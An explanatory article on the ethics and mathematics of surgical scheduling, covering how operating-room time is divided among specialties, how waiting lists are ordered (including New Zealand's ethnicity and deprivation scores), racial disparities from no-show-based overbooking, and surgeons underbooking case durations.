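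Some operating rooms should aim for less than full use. *Multi-criteria optimization scheduling of surgical units* (Croella, Tronci and colleagues, 2022) describes a large public hospital in Rome that sets its utilization target below 100% to leave time for emergencies and long cases. In the paper's model, no surgeon owns a block or has personal patients, so the specialist on duty can perform any of the surgeries. This arrangement removes the dispute over blocks, but it would be difficult to introduce where patients choose their surgeon.

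### Other ways to divide the time

A waiting list from a public children's hospital in Santiago, Chile, shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Báez, Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Operating Room Allocation Framework for Reducing Surgical Waiting Lists*, report these figures for three of its specialties:

| Specialty | Patients waiting | Average wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
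| Ear, nose and throat | 636 | 243 days | 221 days |
| Traumatology (injuries) | 53 | 343 days | 403 days |
| Heart surgery | 7 | 186 days | 36 days |

If the hospital divides operating time by the number of patients waiting, ear, nose and throat surgery gets by far the most. If it goes by how long patients have already waited, traumatology has the best claim. Going by medical need might put the seven heart patients first. Equal shares would give heart surgeons as many hours as the specialty with 636 patients.

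Dividing operating time by past use, as utilization rules do, gives it to surgeons who have shown they can fill it, but a surgeon who has never had a block has no record. Waiting list length reflects demand better, although a specialty can lengthen its list by adding patients who would benefit little from surgery. Equal shares protect newcomers and small specialties but leave some rooms empty.

Medical need probably has the strongest moral claim, but using it requires urgency scores that mean the same thing in every specialty, and the Santiago hospital had no past scores. Dividing time by income would produce yet another allocation. Dexter and colleagues noted in 2003 that surgeons with the same utilization can differ by several hundred percent in what they earn the hospital per hour, after the costs of each case. Dividing time this way is open to the same objection as choosing patients by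 revenue.

### Dividing time by the waiting list

The Santiago hospital used to divide its operating time by habit, and ear, nose and throat surgery and urology both got a much smaller share of it than their share of the demand. Báez and colleagues worked with the hospital on a model that corrects this in two stages.

The first stage divides the hours among specialties. The model estimates how long each waiting patient's surgery will take from the average for that procedure, using records of 12,054 operations. It adds these up for each specialty and sets a target:

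target hours = total OR hours × (hours the specialty's patients need / hours all patients need)

Five rooms provide 195 hours a week. Ear, nose and throat patients accounted for about 38% of the surgery hours needed for the list, so the specialty's target was 73.3 hours. The hospital assigns time in whole blocks of five hours in the morning and three in the afternoon (two on Fridays), so the model can't match every target exactly. It must keep each specialty's hours between the nearest totals above and below its target that whole blocks allow, with at most two rooms per specialty at once. Within those limits, it weights each specialty's hours by its patients' average wait and maximizes the sum. Ear, nose and throat surgery got nine mornings, eight ordinary afternoons and two Friday afternoons, for a total of 73 hours.

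Of the model's value choices, the definition of demand matters far more than the weights. In this one-week test, no specialty ended up more than 1.3 hours from its target, so the weights could make little difference. Because the model measures demand in hours of surgery, ten patients who need four hours each bring their specialty as much time as 40 patients who need one hour each.

The second stage fills each specialty's blocks with its patients, starting with those who have waited longest and skipping anyone whose surgery doesn't fit. Báez and colleagues compared the two-stage method with a benchmark adapted from an earlier model for the same hospital. The benchmark assigns patients directly to rooms and penalizes imbalance between specialties. In both simulations, only one in four patients confirmed the date when contacted, as at the real hospital, and 7% of scheduled surgeries did not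 take place.

| Result | Benchmark | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| One week, five rooms: patients treated | 144 | 130 |
| One week, five rooms: utilization | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| 20 weeks, three rooms: patients treated | 1,207 | 1,337 |
| 20 weeks, three rooms: utilization | 92.1% | 84% |
| Average wait of patients still on the list after 20 weeks | 78.1 days | 60.3 days |
| Median wait of patients still on the list after 20 weeks | 70 days | 42 days |

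Over 20 weeks, the two-stage model treated 130 more patients than the benchmark and left shorter waits, despite its lower utilization. A hospital that judged the two by utilization alone would have picked the wrong one. The researchers attribute the gain to a better balance between specialties. However, their figures work out to about 88 minutes of OR time per patient for the two-stage model and about 107 for the benchmark, so part of the gain seems to come from treating patients with shorter surgeries.

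In the simulations, every case also took exactly its average time, and there were no emergencies. The model may still suit a hospital like this one, partly because staff have to redo the plan whenever patients drop out, and the model is fast. It planned all 20 weeks in 32 seconds, while the benchmark took six hours.

### Measuring equality between specialties

Báez and colleagues measured fairness with the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to study income. They applied both to the hours each specialty received divided by the hours it needed. The Lorenz curve ranks specialties from worst served to best served and plots their running share of the total of these ratios. If all are served equally well, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area of the gap as a fraction of the area under the diagonal.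 Zero means perfect equality, and a value near one means that a single specialty accounts for almost all of the total. If one of two specialties gets 40% of the hours it needs and the other gets 60%, the coefficient is 0.1. At 20% and 80%, it is 0.3.

Over the 20 weeks, the coefficient was 0.06 for the two-stage model and 0.14 for the benchmark. Most of that difference comes from heart surgery, which got only 12% of the hours it needed under the benchmark. Without heart surgery, the benchmark's coefficient, calculated from the published ratios, is also about 0.06. Heart surgery needed just 2% of the hours, but the calculation counts every specialty equally. Neglecting heart patients is a serious fault, but unfairness across the whole hospital could produce the same coefficient.

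The comparison may also make the two-stage model look better than it is. The hours published for that model seem to include whole blocks, filled or not, while those for the benchmark seem to include only booked cases. A low coefficient also doesn't mean patients are well served, since it would be zero if every specialty got only 30% of the hours it needed.

A coefficient for specialties also cannot show inequality between surgeons in the same specialty. The hospital's managers had asked the researchers to leave individual surgeons out of the model because they did not want it used to judge a doctor's performance.

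### Women, men and seniority

Some of the clearest evidence of inequality between surgeons comes from a study of about 1.05 million cataract operations in Ontario between 2010 and 2019, summarized by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024). Female surgeons did about as many operations per day as male surgeons, but they had 12.4 fewer OR days a year and did 172.7 fewer operations. That is about 14 operations for each missing day, so having fewer days could explain the whole gap. The study did not account for part-time work, so some of the women may have wanted fewer days.

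Florida has a similar gap. Dexter, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Surgeons' Gender and Year of Medical School Graduation*, found that women operated on one fewer day a month than comparable men. They suggest that a hospital group investigate if its gap exceeds two days. The cause could be personal preference, biased allocation of OR time, or a lack of referrals. They cite research from Ontario in which male physicians referred patients more often to male surgeons. McGill Health e-News' *Gender bias holds back female surgeons, study finds* describes another study, which found that female surgeons received fewer referrals and less OR time.

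A survey at three teaching hospitals had found that women surgeons were less likely than men to have enough block time for their workload. In a 2023 study, Dexter and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem across Florida. Women had only one case on 54.6% of their lists, compared with 44.2% for men. When the researchers compared surgeons with similar caseloads, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. They concluded that women's lists were shorter because they had fewer cases, not because of bias in scheduling.

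This argument holds only if caseload doesn't depend on access to the OR. A surgeon with less block time can't do as many cases, so comparing surgeons with equal caseloads could hide the bias the study was meant to detect. The study measured lists of cases, not block time, so it can't show whether access affected caseload.

There is less evidence on seniority. The 2022 study found a gap between women and men in every age group, including a gap of one day a month among surgeons who graduated from 2006 onward, so senior men holding on to old blocks can't be the whole explanation. But the study compared women with men of similar seniority and did not test whether senior surgeons get more block time than junior ones.

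A utilization rule could help some of these women and hurt others. The women in Ontario did as much in a day as the men, so they would have a strong claim to more days under a published rule. The median woman in Florida did 13 cases in three months. The simulated surgeon at 65% did more, about 16, so chance alone could put the Florida surgeon on either side of a 75% threshold.

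## Which patients wait longer

After a hospital divides its operating time among surgeons and specialties, someone has to choose which patients get it first. That choice determines each patient's list wait, in weeks or months, and much of the day wait, in minutes or hours. The Strategy Unit's *Ethics Review* (2023), written for England's NHS, points out that no way of managing a waiting list is neutral, because every way puts some people ahead of others.

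### Four ways to order a waiting list

The simplest rule is first come, first served. Patients understand it, staff can check it, and nobody has to compare one person's pain with another's. But the same wait can harm some patients more than others. UHCW (2023), the hospital group for Coventry and Warwickshire in England, gives the example of two invented patients who both wait 18 weeks. William saw his family doctor at the first symptoms and has no other illnesses. He works from home after surgery and recovers fully. Norman, who smokes and has diabetes, saw a doctor only when he could no longer work. He has surgery at a late stage, recovers poorly and loses his job.

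The rule also depends on when waiting time starts to count. In New Zealand, patients who pay for a private first appointment with a specialist can join the public waiting list sooner, according to Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024).

Another method is to sort patients into urgency classes, each with a maximum wait. New Zealand's Southern district aims to treat urgent patients within 28 days, semi-urgent ones within 56 and routine ones within 112. Classes protect the sickest patients, but the waits are fair only if clinicians classify patients by the same criteria. Health New Zealand's reviewers found that the district's staff did this for urgent cases but not for the other two classes. A maximum wait also achieves little without enough operating time. English hospitals are supposed to treat 92% of patients within 18 weeks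 and last did so in 2015.

Points scores allow a finer ranking. In the 1990s New Zealand became one of the first countries to use them, in a system called Clinical Priority Assessment Criteria. A clinician rates the patient on several clinical and social factors, and the weighted ratings add up to a score. Patients with higher scores have surgery sooner, and in many services those below a threshold don't join the list.

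The scores made priorities visible, but in a 2004 study only a fifth of surgeons thought the criteria ranked patients effectively, and nearly three-quarters preferred their own judgment. Another study found that the scores were only weakly related to how much patients' health changed after surgery. How badly patients were functioning beforehand was a much better predictor of that change. Some surgeons also inflated the scores.

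The fourth method is to estimate how much health each patient loses by waiting and to minimize the total. Researchers often measure the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

### Three patients and one bed

These goals can put different patients first. Suppose three patients need surgery, and each will need the only free bed in a specialist recovery unit afterwards. The next patient can't have surgery until the bed is empty again.

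| Patient | Already waited | Time in the bed | Healthy life lost per week of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| B | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 days |
| C | 10 weeks | 1 week | 1 day |

| Goal | Best order | Average wait | Longest wait | Further healthy life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average wait | C, A, B | 12.7 weeks | 21 weeks | 19 days |
| Shortest longest wait | A, C, B | 13.0 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 days |
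| Least health lost | B, C, A | 13.7 weeks | 24 weeks | 7 days |

Patient C goes first if the hospital wants the shortest average wait, because she frees the bed soonest, although she is no sicker than A and has waited half as long. If all three patients needed the bed for the same time, the average wait would be the same in every order and couldn't be used to choose between them. Patient A goes first if the hospital wants to keep the longest wait as short as possible. Patient B, who joined the list last, goes first if the hospital wants to limit the damage to health, and A then waits almost half a year in total.

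### Minimizing lost health at Erasmus MC

*Operating Room Scheduling* (de Jong, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the health-loss approach to 2019 records from Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. It used estimates of how much health patients with each of 72 conditions lose per day of delay, ranging from 0.000185 to 0.004299 DALYs. For each day on the list, a patient loses about an hour and a half of healthy life at the low end and more than a day and a half at the high end.

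The main version of the model minimizes

total = sum of (health lost per day × days waited) + γ × sum of (days past the limit / limit)

The limit is the longest wait the patient's doctor considers acceptable, and γ (gamma) is the weight on exceeding it. A second version replaces the health loss in the first term with 1 / limit, so that only the doctors' limits matter. A third protects the worst-off patient by first making the largest loss to any one patient as small as possible, then minimizing the total without letting anyone lose more than that.

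In the main version, with γ at zero, health loss grows linearly over time. The weeks a patient has already waited add the same amount to the total whoever goes next, so they don't affect who is scheduled next. As more urgent patients arrive, the software can repeatedly pass over a patient whose condition worsens slowly. In the cardiology simulation, some patients waited nearly 700 days.

The simulation made a new schedule every two weeks, with enough operating time for about 80% of the surgeries. The figures for cardiology are only a rough guide, because de Jong reports that the model or code contains a mistake that has not been found.

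| What the schedule minimizes | Total loss (DALYs) | Largest loss for one patient | Lateness | Patients scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health loss alone (γ = 0) | 137.2 | 1.01 | 527 | 79% |
| Health loss and lateness (γ = 3) | 139.7 | 1.01 | 17 | 79% |
| Waits relative to doctors' limits (γ = 3) | 144.2 | 1.01 | 17 | 79% |
| Worst individual loss and lateness (γ = 3) | 151.3 | 0.51 | 18 | 75% |

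Lateness is the second sum in the formula, before multiplication by γ. A patient who waits twice her doctor's limit adds 1 to that sum.

If the figures are roughly right, the penalty for lateness is worthwhile, because it removes 97% of the lateness and raises the total health loss by less than 2%. Protecting the worst-off patient cuts the largest individual loss from about a year of healthy life to six months, but it raises the total loss by 8% and fewer patients have surgery.

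The doctors' limits and the health estimates differed much more in general surgery than in cardiology. General surgery patients lost 42% more health under the schedule based on the limits than under the one based on health loss, compared with 3% more in cardiology. The surgeons may still be right, because the estimates are averages for a condition, while a surgeon knows the particular patient.

De Jong calls a γ of 3 a balanced compromise, but it gives the doctors' limits more power than that suggests. Suppose two patients are both past their limits and will stay past them in either order. One loses 0.002 DALYs a day and has a limit of 90 days. The other loses 0.001 and has a limit of 30 days. The first patient goes first only if

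γ < (0.002 − 0.001) × (90 × 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.045

For pairs like this in the Erasmus data, the switching point was never above about 3. So at the chosen setting, the patient with the shorter limit goes first in practically every such pair, however fast the other patient is losing health. Health loss still determines the order among patients who are within their limits.

### What New Zealand's scores were worth in days

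Two New Zealand districts went further and added social factors to the ranking. Their tools reordered patients whom clinicians had already placed on the list. The one used in the Southern district from May 2023 is simple enough to write out:

score = 0.4 × (days waited / target days) + 0.3 × deprivation decile + emergency or rural points + 1 if the patient is Māori or Pacific

The deprivation decile runs from 1 for the least deprived tenth of areas to 10 for the most deprived. Recent emergency department visits can add as many as two points. Rural patients without such visits get a small allowance instead, because they live farther from an emergency department.

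Because every factor is scored in points, anyone can convert one into another. For a routine patient with a target of 112 days, the one point for being Māori or Pacific is worth 280 days of waiting. The three points for living in the most deprived areas are worth 840 days. Patients in the least deprived areas get 0.3 points, so the gap between the most and least deprived areas is 756 days, or just over two years.

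A routine patient from one of the least deprived areas has 1.6 points after waiting a year, 1.3 of them for the wait. A routine patient from one of the most deprived areas has 3 points on the day she joins the list, so she ranks ahead. The developers apparently did not intend this. They wanted waiting and urgency to make up 40% of the score and deprivation 30%, but those percentages assumed a maximum of four points for waiting, which a routine patient reaches only after more than three years.

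In practice, the newcomer probably did not get surgery before patients who had waited longer. Staff mainly used the tool to choose among routine patients who had all waited a long time, and they could override or ignore it. They opened it 292 times in three months of 2023, and surgeons accounted for six of those. But a hospital that automated the same formula would schedule patients in the order it ranks them.

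Auckland's tool had similar aims but worked differently. Patients started with points for urgency and ethnicity and gained more each day, at a faster rate after a set number of days. Deprivation and living outside the city made little difference. The tool's designers did not want a less urgent patient to overtake a more urgent one who had waited equally long, but the urology version allowed it. Once both had waited 145 to 160 days, a Māori patient in the third of four priority classes could overtake a patient in the first class who was neither Māori nor Pacific. By then, most patients in the first class would have been booked.

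Neither district derived its weights from data on who waited longer and by how much. The Southern team first considered giving ethnicity 40% of the score and ended at 10%, after seeing how different weights changed the number of Māori and Pacific patients among the 700 at the top of the list. The reviewers criticized this method. They could not tell whether either tool had made waits more equal, partly because hospitals had introduced several other measures at the same time. They found no evidence of harm, but nobody had been collecting data on it.

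The reviewers nevertheless judged such tools legally and ethically justifiable. New Zealand law allows measures that help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, as long as the measures are rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. A weight worth 280 days would be hard to defend under that test without evidence that the disadvantage is close to that size.

Surgeons disagreed about the Auckland tool. The Northern Advocate newspaper reported that several were upset that ethnicity affected priority. The head of the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' New Zealand committee backed the tool in the College's *College of Surgeons supports adding an equity lens to patient prioritisation* and said clinical priority was still the most important measure.

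Maxine Ronald, a surgeon quoted in the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, argues that the compromise of counting deprivation but not ethnicity would miss part of the problem. She cites research in which Māori women had the same breast cancer survival in rich and poor areas, while survival among other women varied with deprivation. If living in a richer area doesn't protect Māori patients, deprivation isn't an adequate proxy for ethnicity. But the survival evidence doesn't show how much of the difference comes from waiting for surgery.

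The reviewers recommended that hospitals already using the tools keep them, under strict conditions and with improvements. Health New Zealand decided to stop using them anyway, as RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024) reported.

### Weighting for deprivation in England

England made a similar change with less conflict. According to The King's Fund's *Tackling health inequalities in waiting lists* (2023), national policy on waiting lists explicitly addressed only clinical need and maximum waits until 2020, when NHS England asked hospitals to consider deprivation and ethnicity too. It let hospitals decide how to do this.

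UHCW built a tool, HEARTT, that ranks patients using clinical, social and demographic information as well as time waited. Kiran Patel, the group's medical director, says it has also reduced waits for everyone. Reordering the list can't do that alone, because moving one patient forward moves another back. UHCW would also have to treat more patients. The trade publication HSJ gave the tool an award for its approach to inequality.

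In *Prioritizing Patients from the Most Deprived Areas on Elective Waiting Lists*, Gibbs, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used a model to compare two ways to shorten waits for eight common procedures, including cataract surgery and hip replacement. One cut every patient's wait by four weeks. The other cut waits by six weeks for patients in the most deprived fifth of areas and by about three and a half weeks for everyone else, which kept the total reduction the same.

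The equal cut gained 12,044 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The targeted cut gained 11,752, or 2.4% fewer. Both cuts increased health inequality between rich and poor areas, but the targeted cut increased it less. Even the targeted cut increased inequality because people in the most deprived areas have fewer of these procedures. For example, they made up only 11% of patients joining the list for hip replacement.

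In the study's model, patients from deprived areas gain less health from each week saved, because they have shorter lives and poorer health both before and after surgery. A scheduler that only minimized total health loss would therefore tend to make them wait longer, if its estimates took deprivation into account. The hospital group assumed the opposite in its example of William and Norman, where waiting does Norman more damage. Both could be true of different patients, but a hospital can't assume that maximizing health will help the poor. If it wants to favor them, it has to include that preference in the formula, which seems to reduce total health only slightly.

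### How no-show predictions lengthen the wait on the day

The clearest evidence that scheduling software can make some patients wait longer than others on the day of their appointment comes from clinics. In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019), Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than other patients.

Clinics often book two patients into one slot in case one of them doesn't come. If both come, one has to wait, and so may the patients after them. Software reduces this risk by predicting who is likely to miss an appointment and placing those patients in or right after the overbooked slots. It aims to minimize the usual weighted sum of waiting, overtime and idle time, which can produce unequal waits even if the formula doesn't include race. In researchers' tests, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing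 appointments, so they got more of the slots where waits are likely and waited about 30% longer than other patients.

The patients who turn up are the ones who wait longer. Someone who has never missed an appointment may still get a high predicted risk of missing one because she resembles people who have.

Samorani and colleagues then changed the waiting term to count only the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest. If the software shortens that group's waits so much that another group is expected to wait longer, the term counts the other group instead, which pushes the waits toward equality. This removed the gap at a cost similar to that of the standard method. None of the methods they tried that did not use race achieved both low cost and equal waits.

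Suppose a clinic has 20 patients, ten of them Black, and has to put four of the 20 into two double-booked slots. Seven patients, five of them Black, have a 60% chance of attending, and the other 13 have a 90% chance.

| How the clinic picks the four | Black patients' chance of a double-booked slot | Other patients' chance | Chance that both patients in a slot attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the seven likeliest to miss | 29% | 11% | 36% |
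| Two from each group, likeliest to miss | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Lottery among all 20 | 20% | 20% | 63% |

The second method is as efficient for the clinic as the first, because it still double-books only people who are likely to be absent. But the clinic must know each patient's race to use it. Removing race from the prediction doesn't equalize the chances, since the first method never used race. A clinic that ignores race can equalize them by ignoring the predictions too, as in the lottery, but then far more patients find someone else in their slot.

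### Objections to using race

The main ethical objection to the second method is that it treats patients differently because of their race, even when they are alike in everything the clinic cares about. In the same example, only two of the patients who aren't Black have a high risk of missing their appointments, and both are certain to get a double-booked slot. The five Black patients with the same risk each have a 40% chance of getting one.

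One reply is that the usual method is no fairer to individuals, because it assigns the worst slots using a prediction that may reflect bus routes or a lack of paid leave more than any choice by the patient. Another is that the new objective doesn't favor a particular race, since it protects whichever group is waiting longest and stops once the gap has closed. Neither reply fully resolves the case of the two patients in the example. It may matter, though, that they lose only some time in a waiting room. A rule that moved them back several months on a surgical waiting list would need a much stronger justification.

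The legal risk depends on the country. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids organizations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, from discriminating by race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, and a clinic that used race to assign slots could expect a legal challenge even if it aimed to make waits equal. The method would probably be more likely to pass New Zealand's test, because the clinic can measure the disadvantage and the correction is no larger than the gap.

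Tools that use race also depend on records of it. The New Zealand tools counted patients with no recorded ethnicity as neither Māori nor Pacific, so some of the people they were meant to help may have received no points.

A clinic can avoid the dispute by reducing missed appointments, for example by helping patients with transport, or by overbooking less and accepting more idle time. If it has the resources for either, that seems better than choosing which patients wait longer.

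### Other ways to write fairness into the formula

Samorani and colleagues use a form of min-max objective, which makes the worst result as good as possible. De Jong's third version applies the same idea to individual patients. A stricter form also improves the second-worst result, then the third-worst, and so on. Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues (2026), in *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling*, use this form to share work among radiologists at an Italian hospital. In their tests, moving scans by a day or two was enough to make the workloads much more equal.

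Fairness can also be a constraint. Ambrosi and colleagues describe an appointment model that caps the difference in average waits between times of day. Such a cap is easy to explain, but a scheduler can meet it by making better-off patients wait longer without helping anyone else. Doing so doesn't improve a min-max objective, because it doesn't help the worst-off patients.

Each of these formulas also requires someone to choose whose results to compare. Ambrosi and colleagues' review mentions an operating room model whose fairness goal is to share patients equitably among surgeons. A schedule could meet that goal even if it always put one group of patients last.

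### Race, language and waiting in surgery

The evidence on surgery comes from ordinary hospital practice, where surgeons and staff decide the order. Nobody seems to have measured whether software that schedules surgery makes some racial groups wait longer. The 30% gap found in clinics can't be assumed to apply to surgery, because hospitals don't routinely book two patients into the same operating room at the same time. The closest equivalent to double-booking would be software that predicted cancellations and put the patients most likely to cancel at the end of the day, when delays from earlier cases have added up.

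In *Is There an Implicit Racial Bias in the Case Order*, Kaidi, Hammoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed the start times of 1,663 hip and knee replacements at a large academic medical center from 2014 to 2018. They found no link between race and start time overall or among the 871 knee patients. Among the 792 hip patients, however, Hispanic patients had 2.08 times the odds of a later start, and Black patients had 1.88 times the odds.

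Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. If 20% of the comparison group started late, an odds ratio of 2.08 would mean that about 34% of Hispanic patients did. That would still be a substantial gap, and Kaidi and colleagues warn that staff may be tired or short of resources late in the day. But the finding comes from splitting the data after the overall analysis showed no difference, which makes a chance result more likely. It is also hard to see why the same surgeons would be biased when scheduling hip operations but not knee operations. Surgeons may have ordered cases for other reasons, such as difficulty or how far the patient had to travel.

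Language made no difference to delays in a much larger Canadian study. In *Language Preference, Surgical Wait Time, and Outcomes Among Older Adults*, Reppas-Rindlisbacher, Boblitz and colleagues (2024) followed 35,238 people aged 66 or over who had surgery for a broken hip in Ontario. The median wait was 25 hours for patients who preferred a language other than English and 24 hours for English speakers. In the first group, 51.7% waited more than 24 hours, compared with 50.3% in the second, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics.

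The result is reassuring, but a broken hip is urgent and hard to overlook, so staff have less room to favor anyone than when a patient can wait six months. Waits for planned surgery do seem to depend on who the patient is. Health New Zealand cites a review of countries with universal health coverage in which 21 of 28 studies found longer waits for people of lower socioeconomic status. Points scores don't necessarily prevent this. In a 2006 study of heart bypass surgery in New Zealand, Māori and Pacific patients had slightly higher scores than others, but their final priority did not reflect the difference.

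In Ontario, too, patients who preferred a language other than English waited as long as English speakers but had worse results. Delirium affected 18.8% of them, compared with 14.6% of English speakers, and they also had more heart attacks and longer hospital stays. A scheduler that measured fairness only by waiting time would not have detected these differences.

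## How surgeons adjust bookings to their advantage

Surgeons supply much of the information that scheduling software uses. They estimate how long a case will take, judge how urgent it is and often fill in the patient's priority score. They usually know more about the case than anyone else at the hospital, but they have a stake in when it happens.

### Why a short booking pays

Suppose a hospital wants 133 minutes booked for the earlier case, which has a median length of 120 minutes. A surgeon has a ten-hour block and four such patients. With three half-hour turnovers, the four cases need 622 minutes, so the fourth patient doesn't fit. If the surgeon asks for 127 minutes per case, the total drops to 598 minutes and all four fit.

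The operations still take as long as before. With three patients, the room would almost always have closed on time, but with four it closes late on more than four days in ten, by an average of about an hour. The surgeon gets an extra case and that patient gets off the waiting list sooner, while the staff stay late and later patients wait or go home without surgery.

When cases run late, the surgeon stays late too, and the waiting patients may be her own. But she does not pay for the overtime, as *Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016) points out in explaining why surgeons' estimates can be inaccurate. At the children's hospital in that study, surgeons supplied the estimates and a separate group of nurses and physicians used them to build the schedule.

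In *AI Tries to Improve Surgeons' On-Time Performance*, Dinerstein (2019) draws on more than 25 years as a vascular surgeon. He suggests that surgeons who want to fit five hours of surgery into a four-hour block most often "lie" about the length of at least one case.

### What happened when a Texas center asked surgeons to stop

The most direct evidence comes from *Operative Time Accuracy in the Era of Electronic Health Records* (Elsaqa, El Tayeb and colleagues, 2024), which studied 8,821 operations at three hospitals in a single medical center in Temple, Texas. The records system predicted the length of each case from the surgeon's earlier operations of the same kind, but surgeons and booking staff could change the prediction. In spring 2022, the researchers used a virtual meeting and follow-up emails to explain why reliable times matter and to urge surgeons not to change the predictions.

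A booking counted as accurate if the actual length was within 30 minutes of it, or within 20% for bookings under 150 minutes. Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024), the publisher's account of the study, gives these results:

| | November 2021 to March 2022 | April to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4,243 | 4,578 |
| Predicted time altered | 19.8% | 7.6% |
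| Accurate bookings | 41.7% | 47.9% |
| Underbooked cases | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| Overbooked cases | 19.2% | 20.2% |

The journal abstract gives slightly different figures for underbooked and overbooked cases, but they do not add up to 100%. It also reports that inaccurate OR hours fell by 18%, from 2,383 to 1,954.

Alterations fell by more than half after only a meeting and some emails, and the hospitals did not have to do fewer operations. Because underbooking fell and overbooking hardly changed, Elsaqa and colleagues conclude that surgeons tend to underestimate how long their operations take.

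The study had no control group, though, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the improvement. The first period included the winter wave of Omicron infections, which may have disrupted surgery. The drop in the number of alterations also seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement by itself. Assuming altered and unaltered bookings were each as accurate in the second period as in the first, only 1% of altered bookings would have to be right, compared with 52% of the others, to produce the reported results. Perhaps the surgeons gave up their worst alterations and kept the well-founded ones, which would make the figures easier to believe.

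Altered times also cannot account for most of the inaccuracy. In the first period, 38.9% of cases were underbooked, but surgeons or booking staff had altered the times of only 19.8% of cases. Even if every altered booking was too short, about 49% of the underbooked cases used the computer's prediction. After the campaign, more than half of all bookings were still inaccurate.

Elsaqa and colleagues report that surgeons alter the predicted time to fit in another patient, but also because they distrust the prediction and think it makes too little allowance for complicated cases. A change from 120 minutes to 90 counts as manipulation whether the surgeon makes it because the tumor is small or to fit in another operation.

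### Many small understatements

If a few surgeons greatly understated how long their cases would take, a hospital could find those bookings and correct them. Dexter, Macario and Ledolter (2007) tested this idea in *Identification of systematic underestimation (bias) of case durations during case scheduling*, using 66,561 cases from a university hospital. Bookings fell short by 22 minutes for every eight hours of OR time used. They estimated each case's chance of running longer than booked.

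The hospital's shortfall came from slight underestimates of many cases. Cases so badly underbooked that the chance of an overrun was at least 90% made up less than 1% of OR time, and correcting them would have reduced the shortfall by less than a minute per eight hours. Cases with a 50% to 60% chance of an overrun made up more than 40% of OR time, and correcting those would have reduced it by 20 minutes.

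A hospital can't easily accuse anyone on that basis. A 55% chance of running over is close to the 50% chance an honest surgeon has when booking the median time. The surgeon who asked for 127 minutes when the hospital wanted 133 has only a 43% chance of overrunning on each case, yet she gained an extra operation.

The average for a service reveals more than any single case. At one academic hospital, researchers added up the difference between actual and booked minutes for each service over four-week periods and divided it by the hours the service had used:

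shortfall per eight hours = 8 × (actual minutes − booked minutes) / actual hours

Across 58,291 cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this shortfall ranged from three minutes per eight hours in the best service to 65 in the worst. A 65-minute shortfall is too large to attribute to chance. The worst service may still be honestly optimistic, but the hospital can correct the shortfall either way by replacing that service's estimates with ones based on its past cases.

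Correcting the bookings does not automatically reduce overtime. If the same patients have surgery in the same room, the staff go home at the same hour regardless of the schedule. Overtime falls only if the longer bookings keep a patient off the list or lead the hospital to plan more staff hours. Dexter and colleagues prefer the second option, staffing for the hours the cases will really take, however inaccurate the bookings are.

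### Gaming or knowledge

Surgeons can reasonably reply that they have information the software lacks, because they have examined the patient, seen the scans and decided how to operate. Rosenthal and colleagues found in Philadelphia that about a fifth of cases had no usable history. For those cases, the software's estimates are little better than guesses.

*Improving Operating Room Efficiency* (Bartek, Saxena and colleagues, 2019), a University of Washington study, gives this defense some support. It compared the hospital's existing estimates with machine learning predictions. The hospital's default estimate was the average length of the last ten similar cases. According to Dinerstein, it came within 10% of the actual length in 30% of cases, and surgeons' overrides raised that share by about two percentage points, even though most overrides shortened the estimate. Bellini and colleagues give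 32% for the hospital's standard method, which fits his account, and 39% for machine learning models built for individual surgeons. But the university's press release attributes the 30% to surgeons' estimates, so the size of the gain from overrides is uncertain.

Surgeons may have achieved some of the gain without any special knowledge. The ten-case average was too long by more than 10% in 42% of cases and too short by that much in 27%, so a surgeon who always took a few minutes off would often have been right. This probably explains only a little of the gain, because for the 120-minute case, lowering every prediction from the average to the median raises the share within 10% by less than half a percentage point. Three of the study's nine authors worked for Perimatics, a company that develops such prediction software, so they had no commercial reason to make the surgeons look good.

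Two points is a small improvement, and machine learning did seven points better than the overrides. The surgeons evidently knew something useful, but they either knew less than they thought or didn't put all of it into their bookings. The Canadian data from Kwong and colleagues support the second explanation, since those surgeons' estimates tracked the differences between cases as well as a neural network did but were about 18 minutes short on average. Forecasts can also remain poor after surgeons adjust them. *An Ensemble Learning Approach to Improving Prediction of Case Duration* reports that a hospital's estimates for spine surgery, which combined past averages with surgeons' adjustments, explained only 21% of the variation in actual lengths.

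An experiment in Germany suggests that doctors don't book less than the average length of a case when they have nothing to gain by it. Fügener, Schiffels and Kolisch (2017), in *Overutilization and underutilization of operating rooms*, asked 40 senior doctors to choose booked times for imaginary cases lasting from 100 to 200 minutes. The doctors earned more if the combined cost of idle and overrun minutes was lower. When idle minutes cost more, the best booking was 125 minutes, and the doctors booked 149.5 on average. When overrun minutes cost more, the best booking was 175 minutes, and they booked 162.2 on average. Neither average was clearly below the average case length of 150 minutes.

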